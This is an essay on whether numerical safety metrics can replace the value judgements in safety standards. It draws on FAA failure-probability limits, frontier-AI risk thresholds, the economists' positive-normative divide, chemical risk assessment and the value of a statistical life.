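# Whether safety metrics can settle the value judgements in safety standards

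## What a safety standard decides and what a metric measures

A safety standard is a rule or agreed document that sets out the requirements a product or activity must meet to count as safe enough. Regulators, standards bodies and companies write them for airliners, nuclear plants, chemicals, roads and, more recently, advanced AI models. What counts as "safe enough" depends on which harms matter, how much of them people should put up with, and who bears them. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about those things. Many standards contain a number, such as a maximum probability of an accident or a pass mark on a test, which can make the whole standard look like an engineering finding. How far a number can settle such disagreements is an old question in risk regulation and the philosophy of science, and AI companies and their regulators now face it too.

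Civil aviation has one of the best-known numbers of this kind. In the United States, a failure that would bring down an airliner should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for manufacturers seeking approval of a design. The limit applies separately to each "catastrophic failure condition". A failure condition is a state of the airplane caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all pitch control, and the FAA calls it catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

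Nobody can observe a rate that low before an airplane enters service. One airplane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. So engineers calculate the rate. They look for the combinations of failures that could produce the condition, estimate how probable they are on a flight of average length, and divide that probability by the flight's length in hours. Suppose an airplane is lost only if two independent computers both fail, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. On a five-hour flight, each has a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing, so the chance of both failing is 2.5 in a billion. Dividing by five gives 0.5 in a billion per flight-hour, half the limit.

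That answer depends heavily on the two computers failing independently, and a single leak that soaked both would invalidate it. It also depends on failure rates, which the FAA concedes are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. For that reason the agency writes "on the order of" one in a billion, and it may accept a result up to three times higher.

So far this is measurement, or at least estimation, and it doesn't show why the limit should be one in a billion rather than one in a hundred million. British regulators chose that level, in work that began with Concorde. Regulators also had to choose what it applies to. The FAA defended some of these choices in the preamble to *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation behind the guidance. Canada's aviation regulator argued that any death should make a failure catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing its own past findings, industry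 practice and the European rules. A fatal failure can therefore fall in the class below, "hazardous", where the guidance tolerates a probability a hundred times higher. Gulfstream and two trade associations wanted the hazardous class to cover only people on board. The FAA kept the word "persons", so a mechanic on the ground counts as well. Better data on component failures would not have resolved either dispute.

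### Risks, criteria and thresholds

Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A safety metric is any measured or estimated quantity offered as evidence of how safe a thing is, such as the calculated failure rate above, deaths per kilometre driven, or an AI model's score on a test. A value judgement concerns what matters, how much, or for whom, and facts alone do not settle it.

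Every standard needs some condition under which a person or organisation may take a risk, usually called a risk acceptance criterion. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list several that are not numerical: the people affected have consented, the operator uses the best available technology, or the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They add that each type of criterion may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which its users rarely spell out. The FAA combines two types by requiring that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from a single failure. A manufacturer normally cannot avoid the second requirement by calculating that the single failure is very unlikely.

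A threshold is a level, set in advance, above which someone must add safeguards, investigate further, or stop. Three kinds of threshold are in use or under discussion for AI.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and developers of models above it have additional duties.

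A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards or halt. One example is the ability to give a terrorist working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Several AI companies have written such thresholds into their own policies.

A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which an AI system must not make cybercriminals more than Y percentage points more likely to cause X amount of economic damage. They leave X and Y blank, and choosing them takes a value judgement.

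People ultimately care about risk, which is very hard to estimate for AI. Training compute is easy to count but only loosely connected to harm, and capability falls somewhere between the two. Compute and capability are therefore measurable proxies for risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A company that does this still makes a value judgement about acceptable risk, but it does so when setting the risk thresholds, where outsiders are less likely to notice.

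### From an estimate to a verdict

Take a simple case, a plant with neighbours:

> The plant exposes each neighbour to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. A risk of that size is acceptable in a case like this one, so the risk from the plant is acceptable.

Without the middle line the conclusion does not follow, however accurate the first line is. An analyst who narrows the estimate from "somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000" to "1 in 10,000, give or take a little" has done useful work but has not shown that anyone should accept the risk. The risk counts as acceptable if *r* ≤ *L*, where *r* is the estimated risk, which measurement supplies, and *L* is the limit. Standard risk management uses separate terms for estimating the level of risk ("risk analysis") and comparing it with the limit ("risk evaluation").

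Safety limits vary widely, even for accidents that kill the same number of people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treat a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office treats 1 in a billion as unacceptable and accepts only 1 in 100 billion. An estimate of 1 in 10 million a year would therefore be acceptable under the British limits but 100 times the likelihood that the Swiss office treats as unacceptable. There may be good reasons to set stricter limits for tunnels than for transporting dangerous substances. But those reasons would concern what each activity is worth and who bears its dangers, and a more exact estimate of the accident rate would not provide them.

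One reply is that the middle premise can itself rest on data. Some regulators have used the risks people already run in ordinary life, such as those of driving, as a guide to what is acceptable. This replaces a bare opinion with an observation, but it also adds the premise that people should have to tolerate the same risk from a nearby plant as they do for their own journeys. Someone can reasonably reject that premise, perhaps because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it.

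The first premise also involves value judgements. An engineer can report the rate of catastrophic failures only after somebody has decided that two deaths make a catastrophe and one does not. The FAA also tells manufacturers to handle uncertainty "in a conservative way", which means deciding how cautious to be when the data are insufficient. The argument therefore supports the weaker claim that a value judgement has to enter somewhere before an estimate can become a verdict, but it does not prove that the facts are all in the first premise and the values all in the second.

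For advanced AI, experts have not agreed on the missing premise. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements about thresholds to specialists from government, business, academia and civil society for their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 of the 379 they invited took part. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, but reached no consensus on how to justify any specific one, whether by cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, people's preferences or limits used in other industries. The survey may overstate agreement because, as the researchers acknowledge, its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

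### Three claims about what a metric can do

People who defend numerical limits may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The boldest claim is that a good enough metric can replace the value judgement, so that nobody has to decide what is acceptable. The argument about the plant rules this out if the claim is taken literally, but a more modest version survives. Where everyone already shares the relevant values, or where people's own behaviour reveals the limit they want, perhaps only empirical work remains. The FAA's insistence that numerical analysis should supplement judgement and not replace it isn't evidence against this version, because the agency means the judgement of engineers and pilots about whether a failure could really happen and what would follow, which are questions of fact. A regulator could distrust calculated probabilities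 for purely technical reasons and still believe that, with perfect ones, no value question would remain.

A second claim is that a metric can express a value judgement made by someone with the authority to make it. The number then records a decision already made, much as a speed limit does. One problem is that the person who picked the number may have had no standing to pick it for everyone else. US law charges the FAA with setting minimum safety standards for aircraft, but an AI company that sets a limit for its own model has no comparable mandate over the people the model might harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

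The other danger is that the number may be a poor approximation of the judgement. The FAA's binding regulation defines "extremely improbable" in words, without a figure, as describing a failure condition that is not anticipated during the whole operational life of all airplanes of a given type. Whether one in a billion per flight-hour matches that definition depends on how much the type flies. If all the airplanes of a type together log 10 million hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit has a 1 per cent chance of ever occurring. If they log 500 million hours, the chance is nearly 40 per cent, which hardly fits "not anticipated". The FAA treats the figures as guidelines, so a design that meets them can still fall short of the regulation if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

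Lastly, a metric might make a judgement explicit, consistent and checkable. One can accept this and still reject outright the idea that a metric could replace the judgement. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that sets its limit before estimating the risk will find it harder to persuade itself afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether the company guards against cyberattacks more strictly than against biological weapons, although they grant that risk estimates could show this without a limit.

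They also see how the discipline could fail. Once a limit exists, a company gains from a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough that it could easily produce one "with an added veneer of plausibility". Motivated reasoning would then distort the estimate instead of the limit, so the benefit depends on whether an outsider can check the company's work. Such discipline doesn't always need numbers. Canada's regulator could challenge the FAA over single deaths because the FAA had published its definitions, which are in words.

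### The choices in setting a quantified standard

Writing a numerical safety standard takes roughly seven steps, each involving a choice that measurement can inform but not settle.

1. Divide the work: which assumptions may the people who estimate the risk settle on their own, and which must they pass to the people who decide what to do about it?
2. Choose the harms: whose deaths, injuries and losses count, and how do they add up?
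3. Set the level: how much of that harm is acceptable, and in return for what?
4. Choose the test: which measurable thing will stand in for the risk?
5. Decide how much evidence suffices: is it worse to pass something dangerous or to hold back something safe?
6. Decide who decides: whose judgement binds everyone else, and who gets a hearing first?
7. Maintain the standard: what would justify tightening, loosening or dropping the limit?

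In practice the steps overlap, and a difficulty at one can decide another unnoticed. The FAA does not apply its probability limits to emergency lighting or to certain evacuation equipment, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate the probability of one. It asks instead for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The difficulty of measurement, rather than any view about which deaths matter, determined which dangers the probability limits cover.

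## Dividing the work between modellers and policy advisers

The FAA's probability limits leave out some evacuation equipment because nobody could do the calculation, without anyone having to argue that those dangers matter less. One old proposal for preventing this is to separate estimating from advising and, where possible, give the two jobs to different people. Economists have argued for this since the 1830s, mostly because they feared that theorists would claim too much. Regulators of chemicals and food adopted their own versions from the 1980s onwards, and they worried at least as much about officials pressing scientists for convenient estimates.

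### Theorems, precepts and the art of policy

The English economist Nassau Senior opened his 1836 treatise *Political Economy* by defining the subject as the study of the nature, production and distribution of wealth, whereas some earlier writers had used the name for what was really a study of government. He also wrote that an economist's conclusions, however general and true, "do not authorize him in adding a single syllable of advice" (quoted in Colander and Su, 2015, *Making sense of economists' positive-normative distinction*). His reason was that the theorist has studied only one cause of the general welfare, though an important one, and that advice should come from a writer or statesman who has considered all of them.

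John Stuart Mill's method restricted economists to studying phenomena that bear directly on the desire for wealth, because he thought they could not theorise at all otherwise. Their results would therefore be true only "in the abstract", and anyone who applied them would have to account for what the theory had left out.

John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard Keynes, set out three branches of economic inquiry in *The Scope and Method of Political Economy* (1891). Positive science establishes regularities in how economies behave. Normative inquiry determines what people should aim at. The art of political economy draws on both to produce rules for reaching a given end in actual conditions.

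A government uses all three kinds of work when it limits the risk from a chemical plant. Engineers and toxicologists estimate the risk to the neighbours. Somebody decides that no neighbour should face more than, say, a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year. A law that forbids any plant to exceed that limit might still be the wrong rule. An owner could split one plant into two on the same site, each just under the limit, and expose the neighbours to nearly twice the intended risk. If inspectors cannot check the calculated risk, a rule about the thickness of storage tanks, which they can measure, could protect people better. Neither a more accurate risk estimate nor a firmer view about how much risk is fair would reveal these problems.

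The two-way split between facts and values leaves out this third kind of work because it treats advice as facts plus values. Advice also depends on factual questions that a toxicologist hasn't studied, such as whether inspectors can check a figure. Nor is every "ought" a moral one. Mill's example was the art of mechanics, where an instruction such as "use a longer lever" raises no ethical question. In Colander and Su's reading, Mill and Keynes were not trying to remove values from economics. Keynes hoped that a separate science would make the ethical side of practical problems harder to overlook, because economists would have to address it openly when they applied their results.

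David Colander has spent much of his career trying to revive the third branch. In *The Lost Art of Economics* (1992), he traces its disappearance to a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman, who quoted Keynes's three-part definition and then discussed only the method for the first part. Later textbooks taught two categories, positive and normative. Applied economists had no category of their own, so they borrowed the methods of pure theory.

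Colander borrows Keynes's distinction between theorems, which are conclusions from stated assumptions, and precepts, which are advice about what to do and depend much more on the time and place. Keynes thought that people who confuse the two end up doubting sound theory because the advice drawn from it failed somewhere.

The distinction affects how precise a model needs to be, because policy advice can be only as exact as its least exact input. Colander compares this to the rule about significant digits in arithmetic. Suppose a model shows that full compliance with a new limit would prevent 30 deaths a year, give or take one. If nobody knows whether a third or two-thirds of operators will comply, the limit will prevent roughly 10 to 20. Narrowing the model's margin from one death to a tenth of a death would barely change that range, and could do harm if readers mistook the model's precision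 for the precision of the advice. The economist Lionel Robbins, whom Colander quotes in *Applied policy, welfare economics, and Mill's half-truths*, complained in 1927 that the precision economists could then claim was "largely a sham precision".

That chapter also describes how the older caution faded. From the 1930s economics became a separate university discipline with a narrower training, and new statistical methods raised hopes of identifying the true model from data. Abba Lerner's *The Economics of Control* (1944) drew firm policy rules directly from theory and became the template for undergraduate teaching. Specialists published the limitations of those rules within a few years, but most economists had learned the rules without them. If Colander is right, caveats in the technical literature offer little protection once a simple rule is in general use, and a probability limit or a pass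 mark could easily become separated from its caveats in the same way.

Colander and Craig Freedman gave the separation its current name in *Where Economics Went Wrong* (2019), where they call for a "firewall" between economic science and policy. Scientific researchers would pursue questions without having to show that the answers are useful. Policy advisers would practise a craft that draws on case studies, simple statistics, institutional history and a good deal of judgement. Colander thinks advisers can still be objective if they state the value judgements behind their recommendations. He thinks economists often fail to do this when they recommend whatever is "efficient", because they treat efficiency as a finding when it is one goal among several.

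### Risk assessment and risk management

The regulatory version of the firewall has a different origin. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after years of disputes over which chemicals cause cancer. The committee defined risk assessment as using scientific evidence to estimate the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It defined risk management as choosing among possible responses in light of the estimated risk and engineering, economic, social and political considerations.

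It broke assessment into four steps. Hazard identification examines whether a substance can cause the harm, and dose-response assessment examines how the harm varies with the dose. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people take in. Finally, risk characterisation combines these findings to estimate how much harm to expect, with the uncertainties.

The Red Book committee considered proposals to move risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies into a separate body. It declined to recommend them, partly because assessors and managers need to talk to each other. The book nevertheless has a reputation for separating scientists from officials. The committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management distinct in their thinking and their documents. A reader should be able to tell which parts of a decision rest on evidence about the hazard and which on cost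 or politics.

The committee also recognised that assessment involves policy, because assessors repeatedly reach gaps that the evidence cannot close and must choose among several defensible assumptions. For example, they must decide how to apply results from mice to people. A mouse weighs about 30 grams and a person about 70 kilograms. If equal doses per kilogram of body weight have equal effects, a result from mice applies to people without adjustment. If equal doses per unit of body surface area have equal effects, a person is about 13 times as sensitive per kilogram as a mouse, because surface area grows only with roughly the two-thirds power of weight. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency generally scaled by surface area and the Food and Drug Administration by body weight. The two agencies could therefore derive risk estimates that differed by a factor of about 13 from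 the same mouse data, without either making an error.

The committee called such choices risk assessment policy, to separate them from the later choice of what to do about the risk, and urged agencies to settle them in written guidelines that would apply to many substances. An agency that has already fixed its scaling rule can't switch to the other one when it dislikes a result. But the guideline doesn't make the choice of rule scientific. Someone who prefers the rule with the higher estimate because it is safer for the public has made a value judgement inside the assessment.

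Later committees loosened this sequence by involving officials in the design of the assessment. *Understanding Risk* (1996), also from the National Research Council, argued that an accurate analysis may be useless if it answers a question that none of the people affected are asking. It proposed alternating analysis with deliberation, in which officials, scientists and affected people together decide what the analysis should cover and what its results mean. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the distinction between assessment and management but added a planning stage before assessment, in which managers, assessors and others identify options for reducing the risk and design the assessment to compare them. A detailed estimate of a solvent's danger is of little help if the choice is between that solvent and an untested substitute.

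The European Union went further than the Red Book and separated the institutions. After the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis damaged public trust in official reassurances about beef, the EU's general food law of 2002 created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA gives scientific opinions, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to permit. By law, their decisions must take account of EFSA's opinions, other legitimate factors and the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures while the science remains uncertain. The preamble lists some of these other factors: societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental considerations, and the feasibility of controls, which Keynes would have classed as part of the art of policy.

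This arrangement protects EFSA's scientists from being told what to find. It does less to stop them from settling policy questions without noticing, which was the danger Senior had in mind.

### Questions of fact that science cannot answer

Leaving facts to scientists and decisions to officials works best if scientists can answer the factual questions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that many of the factual questions in regulation are trans-scientific, meaning that people can ask them in scientific terms but science cannot answer them.

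Weinberg's best-known example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies had accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.15 ÷ 30, or half of one per cent (for X-rays, a roentgen and a rem are nearly the same). Testing this directly at the 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice, and even 60 per cent confidence would take 195 million.

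The numbers are so large because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting an increase half as big takes four times as many animals. Detecting an increase of 50 per cent, a hundred times larger than Weinberg's, would take something like 800,000 mice. The small doses to which whole populations are exposed, which regulators most want to know about, are therefore the hardest to study directly.

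Weinberg said much the same about very unlikely accidents. Observing directly how often a reactor suffers a catastrophe might require running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Engineers calculate the failure rate for the one-in-a-billion airliner limit because it is also too low to observe directly.

Calculating the answer to a trans-scientific question requires important assumptions that no feasible experiment can check. For example, 150 millirems of radiation causes some extra mutations if harm is proportional to dose, but may cause none if there is a dose below which the body repairs all the damage. Biologists can offer indirect evidence from cells and exposed populations, which may favour one assumption. But a regulator needs a figure before the question is settled, so somebody has to choose an assumption. One reason to choose proportionality is that underestimating the harm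 would be worse than overestimating it. Philosophers discuss such reasons as "inductive risk".

Weinberg advised scientists to say where science ends and trans-science begins. He expected them to disagree about the boundary, which is understandable because a scientist who places a question inside science keeps authority over it. His argument shows that expertise alone cannot settle a large class of factual questions, yet a firewall that sorts questions into "factual" and "political" has to put them on one side or the other. The argument does not show that policy-makers would handle the mouse question any better, since most of them know less about radiation.

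### Choices made before the assessment begins

Suppose regulators ask whether a genetically modified crop harms farmland birds. The answer depends on the comparison. The crop may do no more harm than a conventional field sprayed with several weedkillers, but much more than an organic field. Someone also has to decide whether the assessment covers only the plant or also the weedkiller that farmers will use with it. An assessor needs answers to such questions before starting, and counting birds can't provide them.

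Erik Millstone, a British scholar of science policy, argues in *Science, risk and governance* (2009) that the standard picture, in which science comes first and policy second, omits the policy judgements that come before the science. These framing assumptions determine which harms assessors should consider, what counts as evidence, and how to treat uncertainty. Experts from different countries have reached different conclusions about the same product, and Millstone thinks different framings often explain this better than mistakes do.

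His remedy is for policy-makers to set the framing openly and in advance, and to be accountable for it. The idea has some official backing. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, adopted working principles under which risk managers should establish risk assessment policy before an assessment starts, in consultation with the assessors and other interested parties. Under this arrangement, policy-makers set the framing, scientists make the estimate, and policy-makers decide what to do about it.

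Scientific and policy work have not always been kept apart in practice. *Policy masquerading as science* (Hartley, 2016) examines how the EU developed its rules for assessing genetically modified animals. EFSA, the scientific body, wrote the guidance. Hartley argues that the guidance contained policy choices and that treating it as a technical document limited who could usefully object. The legal separation between EFSA and the Commission did not prevent this, and may have made it more likely, because anything EFSA produced looked like science.

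Under Millstone's proposal, a minister who sets the terms of an assessment can rig it, for instance by ruling the most worrying harm out of scope. But a minister who leaves the terms to the scientists can still choose scientists whose habits are well known, and nobody outside will see that choice. Critics can at least challenge published terms. A more awkward problem is that nobody can list every choice beforehand. Assessors discover halfway through that two studies conflict or that half the animals died of something else, and they have to decide then what to do. Written terms can therefore take the large, foreseeable judgements away from the assessors, but not the small ones that arise during the work.

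### Models built for a purpose

Economists who reviewed Colander and Freedman accepted much of their diagnosis but had doubts about the firewall. In *Economic methodology for policy guidance* (2021), the philosopher and economist Don Ross uses central banks to explain one difficulty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, their main forecasting models included little about banks and credit. One defence of the modellers is that central banks then saw their task as controlling inflation, and the models forecast what that task required. When central banks began buying huge quantities of bonds to prevent a depression, modellers added financial effects. In Ross's words, "modelling choices followed derived demand for policy advice". He leaves open whether that defence succeeds. If it does, a model can be useful to policy because policy shaped it, and a firewall that kept modellers from knowing the central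 bank's aims would have made its forecasts worse.

In an older case, Arthur Okun set out to measure how much output the United States was losing through unemployment, as part of his work for President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers. In *Potential GNP* (1962) he estimated that each percentage point of unemployment above 4 per cent went with a loss of about 3 per cent of output. At 7 per cent unemployment, the economy was producing roughly 9 per cent less than it could. This estimate gave the Council a clear way to explain what a stronger policy might gain. But the 4 per cent was the Council's target, a judgement about how much unemployment the country should accept to keep prices steady. Had the Council chosen 5 per cent, the gap calculated from the same data would have been about 6 per cent. The metric was useful because it included the target, but this also meant that a reader could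 mistake the target for part of the measurement.

Colander replies that such work belongs to the art of policy in the first place. Ross describes some of his own work of this kind. Economists had tried to calculate the ideal share of South Africa's national budget to spend on roads, but he has seen no evidence that their results influenced anyone, because no single official has the power to divide a national budget on economic grounds. Roads authorities do have budgets, and sometimes ask how to spend them. So Ross and a colleague build models that distinguish 11 kinds of road seal and account for local conditions, and use them to rank roads for resealing. The ranking must meet policy targets that Ross treats as given.

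The roads model is about as closely tailored to policy as a model can be, yet the work was still divided, since the economists did not choose the targets. This suggests that the firewall is better understood as a rule about claims than about people. One person may both build the model and advise the roads authority, but should not present "reseal this road first" as a result of economic science alone, because it also depends on the authority's targets and what the local engineers know.

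People may not follow such a rule. Ross notes that Senior and Mill ignored their own advice when they took positions on the Irish famine. Marianne Johnson (2020), in a review essay also called *Where Economics Went Wrong*, agrees that applied economics would benefit from more art and less calculation, but doubts that the history of the Chicago school, on which Colander and Freedman concentrate, is the best way to show this. She puts more weight on the institutions and incentives inside the profession. Researchers are unlikely to keep to a norm of restraint where journals, funders and governments reward confident recommendations. AI developers who test their own products also face commercial incentives.

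Ross Emmett (2019), reviewing the same book, discusses who practises the art of policy. For much of Mill's and Keynes's lives, most people in Britain could not vote, and policy-makers were gentlemen of a certain class, with an education much like Keynes's. Mill and Keynes could leave the final judgement to "the statesman" without much worry about who he was. In a democracy, saying that a decision belongs to the art of policy does not settle who should make it. An experienced official may know better than anyone how to write a workable limit on risk and still have no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

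### Advice that leaves the values open

Even if assessors cannot avoid value judgements altogether, they can still handle them in several ways. Martin Carrier, a German philosopher of science, proposes in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (2022) that scientists give conditional advice. They would state the social values that a recommendation depends on as separate premises, without endorsing them. Where people disagree about the goals, scientists would work out several policy packages, each serving a different goal.

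Suppose a limit of 10 parts per million on a solvent in factory air would cost industry £50 million a year and prevent 20 deaths, while a limit of 1 part per million would cost £400 million and prevent 24. The looser limit costs £2.5 million for each death prevented, and moving to the stricter one costs £87.5 million for each further death prevented. Under the looser limit, the most exposed workers would still face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death a year. An adviser following Carrier would not recommend either limit outright. The adviser might say that a government willing to spend up to £10 million to prevent a death should choose the looser limit, and that a government which thinks no worker should face more than a 1 in 10,000 risk, whatever the cost, needs the stricter one, provided it brings the risk down that far. A minister who dislikes both premises can ask for a third package.

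Carrier thinks this approach lets scientists give useful advice while keeping most of the ideal of value-free science, and that such restraint may also make the public more willing to trust them. It works well for large, visible choices like the one between the two solvent limits, but less well for the less visible judgements behind the estimate of 20 deaths. Ten independent choices, each between two defensible assumptions, give 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many to present to a minister as separate packages. Somebody has to select a few, and the selection will reflect a view about which disagreements are important. In practice an assessor could vary the handful of assumptions that change the estimate most. If changing the animal-scaling rule alone could raise the estimate from 20 deaths to 260, the assessor ought to tell the minister.

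Kevin Elliott, an American philosopher, gives up the ideal of value-free science and asks how to manage the values in it. In *A Tapestry of Values* (2017) he argues that values can legitimately influence scientific work when scientists are as open as possible about them, when they represent major social and ethical priorities, and when other scientists and the public can scrutinise them. On this view, an assessor may choose the more protective scaling rule because public health matters, provided the report explains the choice and people who object can challenge it. This approach handles small judgements in the middle of an assessment better than Carrier's scheme does. But it requires assessors to distinguish society's priorities from those merely common among assessors, and they have no special way of doing so on contested questions.

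In *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* (2010), Niklas Vareman and Johannes Persson ask what the separation is supposed to achieve. They argue that values from outside science affect assessors in their proper work as assessors, and in more ways than the well-known one of deciding how much evidence is enough. Separation therefore does not keep values out of the assessment, and an agency that claims it does will mislead people. But agencies may have other reasons for separating the two roles. A minister who wants a product approved should not be able to order a lower estimate of its risk, and a separate body with its own budget and the right to publish makes that harder. Separation can also help the public see who is responsible for what. Both purposes require assessors to disclose the judgements they made, but not to keep their work free of values.

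Some division of the work is therefore easier to defend than the usual reason given for it. Someone who wants a particular answer should not produce the estimate, and modellers should not decide, unasked, what everyone else should accept.

### What the modeller may report

Under this modest firewall, a modeller may report a safety metric and everything needed to interpret it: how the team measured it, how uncertain it is, which assumptions the team chose where the evidence ran out, and how much other defensible assumptions would change it. A team that tests an AI model could report that the model completed a simulated cyberattack in 12 of 40 attempts, and that the figure might be higher with better tools or more time. The team could add that a company with a limit of 10 per cent should not release the model. It would overstep if it called the result "low risk" without stating a limit, because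 "low" implies a threshold that nobody has defended.

Setting the threshold is the policy advisers' job. They need to know what the metric measures, whether anyone can check it, how developers will behave once they know the pass mark, and what happens to a model that fails. The researchers who built the test may have no experience of the last three. But they know things that the advisers don't, such as that 40 attempts are too few to reliably tell a 10 per cent success rate from a 15 per cent one. If a strict division of the work stopped the researchers from pointing this out, the advisers could choose a limit that the test cannot enforce.

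Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. This requires both modelling and policy advice, and in a company that sets its own thresholds, the same management oversees both. The company can still give the two jobs to different teams and record which team made which judgement. An outsider could then check whether the company changed the limit after the test results came in.

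## Choosing which harms to count and how to add them up

Suppose a modeller reports that a chemical plant will cause 0.02 deaths a year. Even strict rules separating modellers from policy advisers would allow that statement, because it contains no limit or recommendation, yet the figure depends on an earlier decision to count deaths and leave out a poisoned river.

The 0.02 is an expected harm, which the modeller calculates by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fire that kills one worker, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that kills 100 neighbours. Each danger contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year.

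Other analysts could report different figures for the same plant and the same probabilities without making a mistake. One who counts only people outside the fence would report 0.01 deaths a year. One who counts years of life instead of deaths would no longer rank the two dangers equally. If the worker had 40 years left to live and the neighbours, in a retirement home, had 10 each, the expected loss would be 0.4 years of life a year from the fire and only 0.1 from the explosion. And if the plant replaces an older one that caused 0.05 deaths a year, an analyst could report that it prevents 0.03 deaths a year.

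The unit also affects how a risk sounds. *Safety Standards*, an online engineering textbook from TU Delft, equates a constant extra risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year with about three years of lost life expectancy, and a risk of 1 in a million a year with about one day.

A total also does not show which risks went into it. A plant with twice the fire risk and no explosion risk would score 0.02 too. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) point out in *Beyond the Triplet* that a single risk value hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones.

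### The value of a statistical life

Adding deaths to property damage requires a common unit, and governments usually choose money. The US Department of Transportation currently counts each death that a rule or investment prevents as a benefit of $14.2 million, a figure from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026).

Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a person who would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together, 10,000 such people would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The calculation assumes that people would pay twice as much to remove twice the risk. The department accepts that this fails once the payment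 takes up a large part of someone's income, so the figure applies only to small risks.

Nobody sells reductions in risk separately, so economists have to infer their price. The studies the department relies on compare wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it appear to value the risk at that amount. Real jobs differ in many other ways, which researchers try to adjust for statistically, and the method assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. Surveys can specify the risk exactly, but they only measure what people think they would pay.

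In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued saving a life by the victim's expected earnings, so they counted saving a retired person as worth almost nothing. The later switch to willingness to pay reflected a changed view of what is bad about a death, rather than better data on earnings.

Values also affected which studies counted. For its 2013 figure, the department found 15 wage studies that used a new and more complete census of deaths at work. It dropped six and averaged the other nine, which gave $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The current $14.2 million is the same figure updated for prices and incomes. Two of the dropped studies had estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which the department considered implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The department may well have been right to exclude them, but calling an estimate implausible requires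 some prior idea of what a sensible one would be.

The department also uses one value for everybody, whatever their age or income, although the wage studies do not support this. By an estimate the department used in 2008, the value rises by 0.55 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income, so the value for someone with twice the income would be almost 50 per cent higher. A government that followed willingness to pay consistently would spend more on safety in rich neighbourhoods. The department uses people's choices to set the average value but ignores differences between groups, partly, it says, for policy reasons.

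Another US agency tried treating groups differently. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance for valuing a child's statistical life at twice an adult's, or about $26 million, as a check on its main results. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Some of the reasons it gave in the Federal Register (2026) concern evidence. The doubling relied on four surveys, whose respondents included parents in Milan and Orlando, and some of the differences they found could have been due to chance. The commission also raised objections that were not about evidence. It said that the value of a life would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday, and that doubling the value could look like a way to justify rules the agency already wanted. It also cited economists who recalled the outcry in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower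 value for people over 65.

The commission argued that it could still give children priority, as long as it did so openly and without putting "a thumb" on the cost-benefit scale. That is a good argument for transparency, but it doesn't make the single value neutral, because that value treats preventing a toddler's death as equal to preventing an 80-year-old's.

### Harms without a common scale

Many people find it offensive to value lives in money because they think a life has no price. Economists reply that they are not pricing lives, and the US Department of Transportation says the term "value of a statistical life" has often misled people, since the figure measures the value of reductions in risk and not of "life as such". People accept small risks to save money or time, for example when they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop. A government that refuses to put a price on a life still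 implies one through its spending. If it pays for a $4 million footbridge that should save one life but rejects a $30 million one that should also save one, and the bridges are otherwise alike, it has valued a life at between $4 million and $30 million.

I find no good answer to this for small risks spread over many people.

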